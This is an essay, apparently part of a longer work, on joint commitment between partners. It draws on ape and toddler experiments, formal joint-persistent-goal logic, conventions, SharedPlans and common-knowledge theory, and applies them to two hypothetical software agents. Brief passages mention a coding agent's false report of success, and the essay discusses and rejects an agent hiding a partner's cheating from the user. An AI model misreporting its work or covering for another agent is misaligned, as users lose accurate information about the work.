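*Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* reports tests on 23 apes: 13 adult bonobos, five infant bonobos and five adult chimpanzees. Each played tug-of-war with a human, who abruptly stopped pulling. The game is triadic because the two players interact through an object. More than 60% of the adult apes signalled to the human the first time this happened, and the adult bonobos and chimpanzees didn't differ. The infants rarely signalled, and never on the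 first trial. When they did, they mostly touched the human, whereas the adults often did something connected with the game.

| Who faced the interruption | Partner | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 children, 18 or 24 months | Adult human | All communicated with the partner at least once |
| 3 chimpanzees, 33 to 51 months | Familiar caretaker | No attempts identified |
| 5 infant bonobos | Human experimenter | Rare signals, mostly by touch |
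| 18 adult bonobos and chimpanzees | Human experimenter | Over 60% signalled on the first trial |

Age may account for part of the conflict with the 2006 result. The three chimpanzees in that experiment were juveniles, and adults might have behaved differently. This explanation is tentative because the later study included only five infants, all bonobos. The games also differed. The 2006 chimpanzees cared about food and ignored the trampoline, while the adult apes in the later study apparently liked tug-of-war enough to want more.

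The tool interpretation applies to the apes at least as well as to the toddlers. Nobody can play tug-of-war alone, so an ape that wants to keep pulling needs someone at the other end. To find out whether the ape also thinks of that person as a partner, researchers would have to vary whether it needs the human and why the human stops, as Warneken and colleagues did with children. Without such an experiment, the phrase "potential evidence" in the paper's title is about right.

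Experiments with human partners may also underestimate apes. According to the same paper, bonobos and chimpanzees do try to re-engage each other after interruptions of ordinary social activities, and the inconsistent results come from games with an object. A chimpanzee that doesn't call back a caretaker may not regard play with humans and trampolines as something to restore. Children have an advantage in these experiments because their partners belong to their own species.

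If adult apes call a partner back, then calling back isn't enough to show a uniquely human kind of commitment. Warneken and colleagues note that toddlers also tend to encourage a partner to continue even if the two never agreed to play together. Calling someone back can express a wish for more of the game. A commitment should make some further difference to how children respond, and researchers have found signs of such a difference at about age three.

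### What changes when children have agreed to play together

In 2009, Gräfenhain, Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello compared games that began with an explicit agreement to play together with games that didn't. Three-year-olds expected a partner who had agreed to play to honor the agreement, but didn't expect the same of someone who had merely been playing nearby. When they themselves had to break off a game they had agreed to play, they tended to acknowledge it to the partner, sometimes with something like an apology. In *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* (2013), Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello summarize the result as showing that children of three and older understand that people who act together must either carry on or take leave in some way.

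Taking leave is closer to giving notice than to asking for permission. Adults in the surveys also thought that a walking partner should at least say he is leaving, but they were much less sure that he needed consent. The children's behaviour therefore gives some support to a duty not to leave without notice, but it doesn't establish Gilbert's stronger claim that a partner needs the other's consent to leave.

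Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, tested whether children keep working for a partner after getting their own reward. They had 48 children, aged two and a half or three and a half, work in pairs on an apparatus that gave one child access to her reward early. The other child could get a reward only if the first kept working, which brought the first child nothing more. The three-and-a-half-year-olds readily kept working, and did so more readily than in a comparison condition where the children hadn't been collaborating. The two-and-a-half-year-olds didn't reliably continue for their partners. A second study confirmed that children of that age understood how the task worked, so confusion about it doesn't explain the difference.

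This is better evidence of commitment than a wave at an inactive adult, because the child no longer needs her partner. Without the comparison condition, the result could have meant only that the older children were kinder. They probably were helpful in general, since they gave some help in that condition too, but they helped more when they had collaborated. When Greenberg, Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello tested chimpanzees in a similar situation in 2010, the animals didn't stay committed once they had received their reward.

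Agent A could face the same choice as the lucky child. Suppose A's operator counts A's job as done when all the records have moved, but B still needs A to answer questions about the new layout before the client will work. A has its reward early, and if it shuts down at that point, it leaves the joint goal unfinished.

Gräfenhain and colleagues tested commitment against a wider range of problems in a 2013 experiment. Thirty-six three-year-olds played a puzzle game with a large puppet operated by an adult. For half of them, the puppet began by asking, "Will you play with me?", waited for a yes or a nod, and then played on the same puzzle board as the child. For the other half, the puppet played alongside the child on its own board. The puppet then stopped halfway across the room for 15 seconds to put its cap back on, knocked over a puzzle board, cheated by taking the last pieces, and became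 reluctant to do its part. At the end, the child could divide a reward with the puppet.

Children who had agreed to play with a puppet were more likely to stop and wait for it on the way across the room, help it when it needed help, and take over its role when necessary. The agreement made no clear difference to whether they told on the puppet for cheating or divided the reward equally.

The waiting is perhaps the most telling of these, since each player could fetch a container without the other. The help with the fallen board is harder to interpret. Children who had agreed to play shared the board with the puppet, so they were also repairing their own puzzle when they picked up the pieces, whereas in the comparison group the board belonged only to the puppet. The tool interpretation, or at least self-interest, could therefore explain the help.

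The experiment also can't show which part of the arrangement made the difference. The committed children had accepted an invitation, but they had also spent several rounds coordinating with a puppet that said "We did a good job!" after each one. Even if the invitation made the difference, the result wouldn't decide between Gilbert's and Scanlon's accounts, because a child's nod can count equally as the expression of readiness that Gilbert requires or as the kind of assurance that Scanlon thinks one must honour.

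Three-year-olds also distinguish more kinds of failure than a partner being unable or unwilling to play. In *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role in a Joint Commitment* (Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello, 2018), a game broke down for one of three reasons: the partner child defected, she didn't know how to play, or the apparatus broke. Children protested when their partner defected, tried to teach her when she didn't know how to play, and blamed the apparatus when it broke.

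Michael Tomasello is an author of nearly all the studies of children described here, and many of the children lived in German cities, so the studies are not fully independent. Children elsewhere may take leave of a partner differently, or start doing so at a different age.

### What A could copy, and what it shouldn't

Agent A could copy several of these distinctions without having anything like a child's feelings about its partner. It could record whether B accepted a joint task or was only working nearby, since three-year-olds hold a partner to a task only if the partner agreed to it. It could treat the joint goal as unfinished until B has what it needs, even if A's own part is complete. It could also message B before leaving. These behaviors require only a record of the agreement and of who still depends on whom, but many agents lose that record when a summary replaces the conversation.

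A would also benefit from distinguishing a partner who can't continue from one who won't, but would have trouble doing so. In the experiments, the adult made her reason for stopping obvious. The child saw the train fall and heard "Oh, whoops!" B's silence comes with no such cue, so A would first have to find out why B stopped.

The toddler experiments also don't show how long A should wait. In the 2006 and 2012 experiments, the adult always started again after 10 or 15 seconds, so a child who had been through a few interruptions had good reason to expect that waiting would work. Nobody tested what the child would do if the adult never started again, which is the case A has to plan for in the migration.

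We can't infer what A ought to do from what children do. Three-year-olds might wait for a partner because they understand what partners owe each other, because adults have taught them to, or because they like company. Recommending that A wait requires a further reason, for example that B relied on A or that the user is worse off if A goes on alone. Similarly, a child who takes over a reluctant partner's role in a puzzle is being generous and does no harm, but A could do real damage by taking over the client while B is still writing it.

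In the cheating test, Gräfenhain and colleagues expected children who had made a commitment to be more likely to cover up for the puppet, because adults are sometimes loyal enough to hide a partner's cheating or even lawbreaking. These children did not clearly differ from those who had made no commitment. Even if every three-year-old had shown such loyalty, we would have learned something about how human partnerships work, but that would not be a reason to build an agent that hides its partner's cheating from the user.

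## The joint persistent goal: a formal rule for when to stop

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) defines joint commitment as a joint persistent goal, with a fixed list of conditions for dropping the goal. The definition is precise enough to prove what an agent must do when it learns something about the goal that its partner doesn't know. The paper uses it to derive a duty, for people and programs alike, to tell the partner. Three-year-olds also tend to let their partner know when they have to break off a game they agreed to play.

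### Why individual intentions don't hold a convoy together

Suppose one driver leads another, who will follow until he knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does. They also mutually believe this, meaning both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on. According to Levesque and colleagues, Tuomela and Miller, and separately Grosz and Sidner, had analysed joint intention in essentially this way.

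The arrangement fails if the leader realizes that he doesn't know where the follower lives. He can't keep intending something he believes impossible, so he drops the intention, and nothing stops him from speeding off and leaving the puzzled follower behind. The follower might likewise recognize the road and pull over to enjoy the scenery, since he believes the job is done.

It can fail even if neither driver has learned anything of the kind and both are considerate. If the follower stops because of car trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on. The leader might stop too, but if the follower isn't sure of that, he may be reluctant to pull over at all. A and B have the same problem if each merely intends to do its half of the software change. When B goes silent, A can take the silence to mean either that B has finished or that B has found the client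 impossible to write.

In a successful convoy, the follower signals when he knows the way, and without that signal the leader assumes he is still following. Levesque and colleagues wanted the definition of acting together to imply this behaviour, so that the drivers wouldn't have to agree on each signal beforehand.

### How a single agent persists

They started from a definition that Cohen and Levesque had written for one agent. It uses the following notation.

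| Notation | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| (BEL x p) | x believes that p is true |
| (GOAL x p) | x has p as a goal |
| (MB x y p) | x and y mutually believe that p is true |
| ◇p | p will be true at some point |
| □p | p is true from now on |
| ¬, ∧, ∨ | not, and, or |
| (UNTIL s r) | r stays true until s becomes true |

An agent x has a persistent goal p, relative to a reason q, under these conditions:

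```
(PGOAL x p q) =
    (BEL x ¬p)
  ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)
  ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)]
           (GOAL x ◇p))
```

In words, x believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true. It will keep wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q, its reason for wanting p, no longer holds. Often q is a larger goal. For example, A might want to move the customer records only because it wants to ship the change. If A drops the goal of shipping the change, it can also drop the goal of moving the records.

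The conditions concern what x believes, so an agent that wrongly believes it has finished will stop. An agent that believes p is impossible must stop, because the logic requires its goals to be consistent with its beliefs. Boredom, rising costs and better offers aren't grounds for stopping unless q includes them.

Researchers still use this idea of commitment for artificial agents. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) counts an agent as committed to a goal if a numerical measure of its intention stays high and falls significantly only when the agent believes the goal is complete or unachievable.

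### The obvious joint version and why it fails

To get a joint version, one could treat the two agents as a single agent and replace belief with mutual belief throughout. Levesque and colleagues tried this first:

```
(MG x y p) = (MB x y [(GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (GOAL y ◇p)])

First attempt:
(JPG x y p q) =
    (MB x y ¬p)
  ∧ (MG x y p)
  ∧ (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)]
           (MG x y p))
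```

Agents x and y have a mutual goal (MG) of p if they mutually believe that they both want p. Under this attempted definition, they have a joint persistent goal if they mutually believe that p isn't true yet, have p as a mutual goal, and will keep that goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that the condition q no longer holds.

If x alone discovers that p is impossible, it has to drop the goal, and the mutual goal is gone. But the definition requires the mutual goal to last until x and y mutually believe that p is impossible, and y has heard nothing yet. The condition has failed, so x and y never had a joint persistent goal. The definition would fit only pairs in which neither agent can ever learn anything about the goal before the other does.

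If the commitment lapsed as soon as the two agents no longer mutually believed that p is achievable, either could quit whenever it became unsure about the other, and the convoy would break up as before.

### The weak goal

When a single agent discovers that its goal is impossible, it automatically knows enough to stop. When one member of a team discovers this, the team doesn't. Levesque and colleagues therefore give that member the job of telling the others, through what they call a weak goal:

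```
(WG x y p) =
    [¬(BEL x p)  ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)]
  ∨ [(BEL x p)   ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y p))]
  ∨ [(BEL x □¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y □¬p))]
```

An agent with a weak goal is in one of three situations. It may still want p and not yet believe that p is true. It may believe that p is already true and want to share that as a mutual belief with its partner. Or it may believe that p will never be true and want that to become a mutual belief.

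The final definition requires only weak goals to persist:

```
(WMG x y p) = (MB x y [(WG x y p) ∧ (WG y x p)])

(JPG x y p q) =
    (MB x y ¬p)
  ∧ (MG x y p)
  ∧ (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)]
           (WMG x y p))
```

At the start, both agents must really want p and mutually believe that they do. From then on, A can assume only that B is either still working on the client or trying to tell A why there is no longer any point.

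### Where the duty to inform comes from

Let p be "the new database and a matching client are in use by Friday". While testing the client, B discovers that one component can't read the new layout and that nobody can replace it in time. The main theorem then works like this:

1. B believes that p will never be true. Since its goals must be consistent with its beliefs, it no longer wants p, and the joint persistent goal is over.
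2. A doesn't know this, so there is no mutual belief that p is impossible. The weak goals that A and B took on at the start must therefore persist.
3. B's weak goal can't consist in wanting p, which B has dropped, or in believing that p is true, since B believes the opposite. B must therefore want A and B to mutually believe that p is impossible.
4. B will keep wanting this until they do mutually believe it, so B has a new persistent goal, which in practice means telling A.

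The proof holds only if B does not change its mind about p in the meantime. A parallel theorem shows that if B gets everything working, it can't just exit, because it is now committed to telling A.

Levesque and colleagues add that a partner must be prepared to show that the goal is complete. They think this explains why contracts have concrete deliverables, and point out that a contract requiring someone merely to think about something would be odd. Showing the work also protects against honest mistakes. If A and B both believed a false report of success, like the one from Khatua and colleagues' coding agent, their joint commitment would end without a working client.

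A keeps the goal until B's message arrives, even if A believes that B is about to tell it to stop. This looks wasteful when A has to move back every record it moves in the meantime. Levesque and colleagues answer that A can rely on B to rescue it from a futile job. They also compare the alternative to the prisoner's dilemma, because if each partner quit at the first sign of doubt, the project would collapse and both would be worse off. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) say that the agents accept some overhead in exchange for an arrangement that can survive certain failures and misunderstandings.

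How good the trade is depends on how quickly B's message arrives. But keeping the goal doesn't oblige A to move records every minute. Levesque and colleagues say that partners in a joint action aren't committed to their own parts in isolation, since acting alone may be useless or worse, as when one person tries to lift a piano. A can therefore hold back the orders until B answers and remain just as committed to shipping the change.

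A also has to believe what B tells it. If A thinks that somebody could patch the component, the two don't yet mutually believe that p is impossible, so B has to keep trying to convince A while A keeps pursuing the goal. Once they agree, the definition doesn't require A to move the customer records back. A and B would need a second joint goal for that, such as leaving the database in a layout that some client can read.

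### What follows when B has gone

A joint persistent goal also gives each partner an individual one. As long as A believes neither that p is true nor that it is impossible, A and B can't mutually believe either, so A's weak goal has to persist. During that time, A can hold the weak goal only by wanting p. A therefore can't drop the goal merely because it suspects that B has dropped it or that B suspects A of having done so. A's commitment depends on the status of the goal, and B's silence is little evidence of that.

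The table applies the definition to the five reasons B might stop. For the crash, it applies the definition only to A, because a crashed process has no beliefs or goals.

| Why B stopped | What follows for B | What follows for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B missed a message | Keeps the goal | Keeps the goal |
| B crashed | Nothing | Keeps the goal until A believes that it is complete or impossible |
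| The task is impossible | Drops the goal and must tell A | Keeps the goal until A believes B |
| B's operator reassigned it, and B says so | Violates the definition, unless q covers reassignment | No guidance, unless q covers reassignment |
| B got a better offer | Violates the definition | No guidance |

If B has crashed for good and nobody can replace it, A will come to believe that the goal is impossible. A then drops the goal and takes on the duty to inform. There is no point in telling B, but if a third agent on the team is still testing a client that will never ship, A has to tell that agent.

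Whether B is indispensable can depend on how the partners worded the goal. If p is "the new database and a matching client are in use", another agent C can write the client, and A should keep going. If p is "A and B ship the change together", B's permanent departure makes the goal impossible at once. Levesque and colleagues define a joint intention in the second way, as a joint commitment to A and B having done something as its only agents, while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it. If C writes the client, A and B haven't carried out their joint intention, even though the user gets the same software. Designers who want A to carry on without B should therefore define the goal by its outcome.

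The definition is least helpful when B drops p for a better offer. B still believes that p is possible and unfinished, but it neither wants p nor wants to tell A anything, so it doesn't even have a weak goal. Read strictly, the definition then implies that A and B never had a joint persistent goal, just as the first attempt did in the case of private discovery. Gilbert would say that B is violating a commitment that still stands, but under this definition B had no commitment to violate. The definition also doesn't settle whether A may stop, call B back or find someone else.

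Levesque and colleagues admit that their account gives no criteria for avoiding deception or for recognizing true commitment. They also hold that two parties have no joint commitment if one is suspicious of the other's goals, even if the other thinks they do. They note that this is why international treaties usually depend on ways of verifying compliance.

This limits the rule about suspicion, which protects honest partners from misunderstanding each other but offers little to an agent whose partner is dishonest. The joint goal can survive A's suspicion that B has found the task impossible and hasn't yet reported it, because B would still have a weak goal. If A suspects that B has betrayed it, A no longer believes that B has even a weak goal, so the mutual belief that the definition requires is gone too.

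### The escape condition

The partners can cover other reasons for stopping by writing them into q, an escape condition. Levesque and colleagues suggest that q could become false when an expiry date arrives, or when the partners have a disagreement they can't resolve. Once the partners mutually believe that q is false, the commitment ends, whatever the status of p, because that mutual belief "amounts to an agreement to dissolve the commitment".

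If q is "B's operator has not reassigned B", B can properly end the commitment by announcing that it has been reassigned, as long as A believes it. Partners who both simply want to stop also need a suitable q, such as "we both still want this", because a shared change of mind is not one of the conditions for ending the commitment. On Gilbert's account, partners can rescind a commitment together.

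The 1990 definition has a gap here. None of the three kinds of weak goal mentions q, so if B privately learns of its reassignment, it has to keep wanting p until A finds out, but has no duty to tell A. Later versions add a fourth kind. In the notation of Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (1996), it is:

```
(BEL x ¬q) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y ¬q))
```

An agent that discovers that q is false may now drop the goal, but it must try to make this mutual belief.

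Smith and Cohen also use q to describe requests. If A asks B to write the client and B confirms, they have a joint persistent goal in which q is A's commitment to getting the client from B. If A withdraws the request, B can stop once both know this. The small model that carried out cancelled promises in Wei and colleagues' test in effect persisted after q had become false. If B refuses the request, A has no team obligations to B and may get the client written some other way.

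The logic allows B to propose "nobody has offered B more money" as q. A commitment with that escape condition would be worth little more to A than B's current preference, so A should examine q carefully before agreeing.

An expiry date also helps when messages may be lost. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that the partners can always reach the correct mutual belief, but theorists of distributed computing have proved that they can't over an unreliable channel. If both partners agree on a date in advance, each can check it against its own clock, so stopping doesn't depend on a last message getting through. Without a date, A could remain committed indefinitely to a goal whose status it can't settle with B.

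### Setting the rules for leaving separately

In *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Jennings objected that the joint persistent goal "hardwires" the conditions for dropping a commitment, along with a fixed code of conduct toward the other members. He distinguished a commitment, which is a pledge to do something, from a convention, which is a set of rules about when to reconsider the pledge and what to do then. Two pairs of agents could therefore make the same commitment under different conventions.

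He did think that every joint commitment needs a minimum convention. A member must tell the others if its commitment to the shared objective changes, or if it no longer wants to pursue that objective with this team. When one member's commitment changes, the others must work out whether the joint commitment is still viable. These rules apply whatever the member's reason for leaving. If B leaves for a better-paid job, it must tell A, as most people in Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's survey expected of a walking partner. If A finds out without being told, it must still check whether it can ship the change without B.

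Jennings's fuller convention, which he calls joint responsibility, distinguishes the goal from the plan for reaching it. If B has crashed, the agreed plan can't work, so A drops the plan but keeps the goal. A tries to make a new plan with the same agents, perhaps by restarting B and giving it a simpler client to write. If that isn't possible, A looks for a plan with a different team and gives up the goal only if it can't find one. Jennings built this convention into a system for managing electricity transportation and reports that it kept the agents well coordinated even when conditions were unpredictable.

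Conventions can also take the burden of communication into account. In one of his examples, an agent that gives up an unattainable commitment always tells the agents that can't succeed without it. If the channel isn't overloaded, it also tells those that would have benefited. Under that convention B would always have to tell A, since the database is no use without the client.

Constantly reconsidering a commitment also uses a lot of resources. Jennings describes experiments by Kinny and Georgeff (1991) in which "bold" agents that never reconsidered their plans outperformed agents that sometimes did, and the most cautious agents did worst. He adds that a more sophisticated convention becomes much more useful when the surroundings change quickly. The experiments give modest support for not having A reopen the whole question after every unanswered message.

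Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Formalizing the Cooperative Problem Solving Process* (1994), turned conventions into a formal definition. A convention is a list of pairs, each consisting of a condition and a goal that an agent must adopt if it believes that the condition holds. They reproduce the essentials of the joint persistent goal with three pairs:

| If an agent believes that | it must aim for mutual belief that |
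| --- | --- |
| the goal is complete | the goal is complete |
| the goal is impossible | the goal is impossible |
| the reason for the goal no longer holds | the reason for the goal no longer holds |

The commitment ends when the agents achieve the aim in any one of the pairs. A designer could add a fourth pair for reassignment by an operator, which would give B a legitimate way to leave. A suitable q would have much the same effect, but a convention can also specify what the remaining agent should do afterwards.

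This flexibility means that somebody has to choose the convention. If A and B follow different ones, A may wait for a notice that B never thought it had to send. Jennings says the partners should ideally be mutually aware of the convention they are using. They can negotiate one, or the system's designer can impose the same one on everybody, which saves the agents negotiation time.

### Commitment to a partner's success

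Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, emphasize helping more. In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Dan intends *to* make the lasagna, so he has to work out how and then do it. Kate intends *that* Dan be able to make it. She doesn't plan his cooking, but she can't knowingly plan an appetizer that needs their only lasagna pan. If they are making a cake for dessert and Dan's egg whites won't whip, she may help him work out what has gone wrong.

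Partners with a joint persistent goal both want the whole job done, so they won't intentionally make each other's part impossible. In what Grosz and Kraus call a SharedPlan, the members mutually believe, for each subtask, that all of them are committed to the success of whoever has taken it on.

A SharedPlan can also be partial, meaning the members haven't yet settled every step or decided who will do what. If one of them turns out to be unable to do its part, the plan may become partial again. Suppose B reports that it can't write the client. Nobody is now assigned to write it, so A and any other members have to consider adopting the intention that somebody write it. An agent that adopts this intention must consider actions that would help, such as writing the client itself or trying to persuade another agent to do so. It can also contract the job out. But A can intend to write the client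 only if it believes it can.

With a joint persistent goal, A would still want the change to ship and might well work out the same options. A SharedPlan shows A directly which part of the plan is missing, but several members may try to fill the gap at once. Grosz and Kraus leave it to designers to weigh the time needed to choose one agent against the work wasted when many consider the same job.

SharedPlans help less if B can write the client but won't. In the formal definition, the members commit to B's success by intending that B be *able* to do its part. When B leaves for a better offer, it is still able, so this kind of help won't get the client written.

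*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) still cites both Cohen and Levesque and Grosz and Kraus for the idea that a plan is a form of joint commitment. It also warns that even when a goal is machine-readable, participants may interpret it incompatibly, and it may go out of date. A and B could store "ship the change" in a shared file and still disagree about what B's departure means for the goal, because B thinks only the two of them can achieve it, while A thinks anyone may finish it.

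## How agents can represent that the goal is shared and known to be shared

Agents need mutual belief both to form a joint persistent goal and to end it. For example, A and B might form one when they mutually believe that they both want to ship a change, and end it when they mutually believe that shipping it is impossible. If the network sometimes loses messages, A and B can never be certain that they have reached mutual belief, so agents that cooperate anyway must rely on something weaker.

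### From "everyone knows" to common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, defined the levels of shared knowledge for networks of computers. They assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that its knowledge depends only on what it started with and what it has observed since. If K_A f means that A knows the fact f, the levels for two agents are:

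```
E f       = K_A f ∧ K_B f            (everyone knows f)
E² f      = E (E f)                  (everyone knows that everyone knows f)
E^(k+1) f = E (E^k f)
C f       = E f ∧ E² f ∧ E³ f ∧ ...  (f is common knowledge)
```

Mutual belief has the same structure, except that the beliefs can be false.

Let f be "B has agreed to write the client". B sends its acceptance and A receives it, so both know f. But B can't tell whether the message arrived, so it doesn't know that A knows f, and E² f (both know that both know f) is false. If A sends an acknowledgement and B receives it, E² f becomes true, but A doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived, so E³ f is false. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other agent knows.

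The higher levels can matter in practice, as the muddy children puzzle shows. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have known he was muddy, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second time.

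Without the announcement, neither child could have worked this out. Alice would have thought that she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she wouldn't have known that Bob knew there was any. Telling each child privately wouldn't have helped, because Alice still wouldn't have known that Bob knew. For the same reason, a user who wants A and B to count on each other should post the instructions in a thread they both read instead of sending each a private copy.

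*Common knowledge revisited* points out that the definition seems to require each agent to learn infinitely many facts. Halpern and Moses avoid this with an equivalent condition, C f = E (f ∧ C f), under which everyone knows both f and that f is common knowledge. The children need only learn that their father said it in front of both of them, because every level of knowledge follows from that. An agent could likewise store one entry, "posted where we both read it", instead of an endless list.

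### Why messages alone aren't enough

Jim Gray introduced the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two generals on separate hilltops will win if they attack at the same time, but whichever attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general plans to attack unless a message gets through, and neither will attack without being sure the other will.

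No exchange of messages solves the generals' problem. Halpern and Moses prove this by looking at the last message. Suppose some procedure did guarantee a joint attack, and take the case in which the generals attack after the fewest delivered messages.

1. At least one message must have arrived, because otherwise neither general would attack.
2. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. If the enemy had captured the messenger on that trip and on any later ones, the sender would have noticed no difference and would still have attacked.
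3. The procedure guarantees that neither general attacks alone. The other general must therefore attack even without the last message.
4. The generals would then attack after one message fewer, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number.

So the generals never attack, even on a night when every message gets through.

Halpern and Moses also prove, more generally, that if messages can get lost, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge without any messages. A learns only through messages that B has agreed, or that B has found the client impossible. So the partners cannot establish or end a joint goal with common knowledge over such a channel.

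The problem is still unsolvable if the generals require only that the second attack *eventually* follows the first. Even if every message is sure to arrive, messages can't create common knowledge when there is no limit on how long they take. A small uncertainty about timing is enough to prevent it. Suppose a message takes either no time or exactly one second, and nothing in it shows when it was sent. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" then takes another second, so the pair never reaches all of them.

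Halpern and Moses acknowledge that this looks like a paradox, since people and computers reach agreements all the time. They answer that only perfectly simultaneous action needs common knowledge, and most cooperation doesn't have to be simultaneous. A can wait to move the orders until B reports that the client is ready. A has to know that the client is ready, but B doesn't have to know that A knows, and a lost message only causes a delay. The final switch, when customers get the new client just as the new layout goes live, is more like the generals' attack. A and B can avoid that problem by having one program carry out both halves.

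The theorem also concerns knowledge, whereas the joint persistent goal requires only mutual belief. A and B could have mutual belief immediately if each assumed that its messages arrived. Halpern and Moses call this interpretation "eager". They argue that agents can safely act as if they had common knowledge when nothing they will ever observe could contradict it. Over a lossy channel, however, the mutual belief may be false. For example, B may assume that A has heard about the impossible client when A has not and is still moving records.

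### How sure is sure enough?

An agent that can't be certain can still judge whether its partners are confident enough to act. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with belief to at least some probability p. A fact is common p-belief if each agent gives it a probability of at least p, each gives a probability of at least p that all of them do so, and so on without end.

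They also showed how to avoid checking the levels one at a time. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with probability at least p.

Suppose A asks B to write the client, and B is equally likely to accept or decline. B sends "yes" if it accepts and nothing if it declines. The network loses each message independently with probability 0.05. If B's "yes" arrives, A is certain of this and B believes it with probability 0.95, so the event "B's yes arrived" is 0.95-evident. Both agents are then also certain that B agreed, so the agreement is common 0.95-belief after a single message. The probability doesn't shrink at higher levels of belief about each other's beliefs, because every level follows from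 the same event.

The table gives the highest p for which B's agreement is common p-belief. An acknowledgement does not raise this value, although it seems as though it should.

| What the agents send | What happens | Highest p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B's "yes" | It arrives | 0.95 |
| B's "yes", then A's acknowledgement | Both arrive | 0.95 |
| B's "yes", then A's acknowledgement | The acknowledgement gets lost | about 0.49 |
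| Two copies of B's "yes" | At least one arrives | 0.9975 |

When both messages arrive, B knows that A received its message, but A still sees a 5% chance that its acknowledgement got lost. When the acknowledgement does get lost, B hears nothing. Either B's message got lost (a 5% chance) or A's acknowledgement did (0.95 × 0.05, a 4.75% chance). B is therefore only 49% confident that A received its message. If B hadn't been expecting an acknowledgement, its confidence would have stayed at 95%.

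How high p should be depends on the payoffs. Suppose shipping together is worth 10 to the user, while one agent going ahead alone leaves the user 90 worse off. Going ahead is worthwhile if 10p > 90(1 − p), which means p must be above 0.9, and one message is enough. If going ahead alone leaves the user 990 worse off, p must be above 0.99, and B should send its "yes" twice.

In this example, the acknowledgement mostly changes which agent risks working alone. If B goes ahead as soon as it has sent its acceptance, B has a 5% chance of working alone. If B waits for an acknowledgement and A goes ahead on receiving the "yes", A has a 4.75% chance of working alone. Sending copies reduces the total risk, but only if the losses are independent, and an outage could easily destroy both copies.

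### Public records, deadlines and acknowledgements

Partners can avoid some of these problems by writing to a record they both read. Halpern and Moses note that if processors share a memory and base their knowledge only on its contents, anything one of them knows is common knowledge. A and B would come close to this if both read the same task file before every step.

A and B wouldn't quite have common knowledge, because they read the file at different moments. After B records that it is leaving, A works from outdated information until it next reads the file. Distributed databases have the same problem, since different sites record a transaction at slightly different times. But if each agent is sure to read the file at least once a minute, A and B can have what Halpern and Moses call ε-common knowledge. This means that within a period ε, here one minute, everyone comes to know both the fact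 and that they have ε-common knowledge of it. That is enough for actions that can happen up to a minute apart. If the connection to the file can fail indefinitely, A and B face the generals' problem again.

A clock that both agents can see is an exception to the theorem about messages. At five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, whether or not any message gets through, so an expiry date can end a commitment even when messages get lost. A and B can't make the date itself common knowledge over the lossy channel, but their developer can build it into both before they start. Drivers know what a red light means in a similar way, as members of a community. Clark and Marshall, whom Halpern and Moses cite, described community membership and joint presence at an event as the two basic sources of common knowledge.

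The agents' clocks can differ slightly. Suppose they differ by at most one second and every message arrives within two seconds. If agent A timestamps a message 12:00:00, each agent can treat the message's contents as shared once its own clock shows 12:00:03. Halpern and Moses call this timestamped common knowledge. It works only if delivery is guaranteed.

People in conversation also settle for less than certainty. Clark and Brennan (1991) used the term "grounding" for how speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough for current purposes. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes how speakers monitor each other's comprehension, ask for clarification and repair misunderstandings.

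This standard differs from delivery. A network receipt shows only that B's computer has the message, and "OK" shows only that B has responded to it. If B replies, "I'll read customers and orders from the new layout, and I'll tell you before I release the client", A can check whether they have the same plan in mind. The longer reply is worthwhile when a misunderstanding would do a lot of damage, just as p should be higher when failure would do more damage.

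### What an agent could keep in memory

An agent can represent that a goal is shared and known to be shared by modeling its partner's reasoning, including the partner's model of the agent. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built language-model agents that do this to a fixed depth. A depth-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. A depth-1 agent predicts what a depth-0 partner would do and chooses the action that fits best. A depth-2 agent predicts what a depth-1 partner would do.

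Reasoning at greater depth about a partner's reasoning doesn't reliably help. In one repeated game, two agents each chose one of two options without communicating, and scored only when their choices differed. Pairs whose depths differed by one always earned the maximum of 75 points. Every other pairing scored zero when agents could see only the partner's last move, and those pairs averaged no more than 22 points when agents had a running count of the partner's choices. Two agents at depth 1 fail like two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both swerve to the same side, because each expects the other to keep going.

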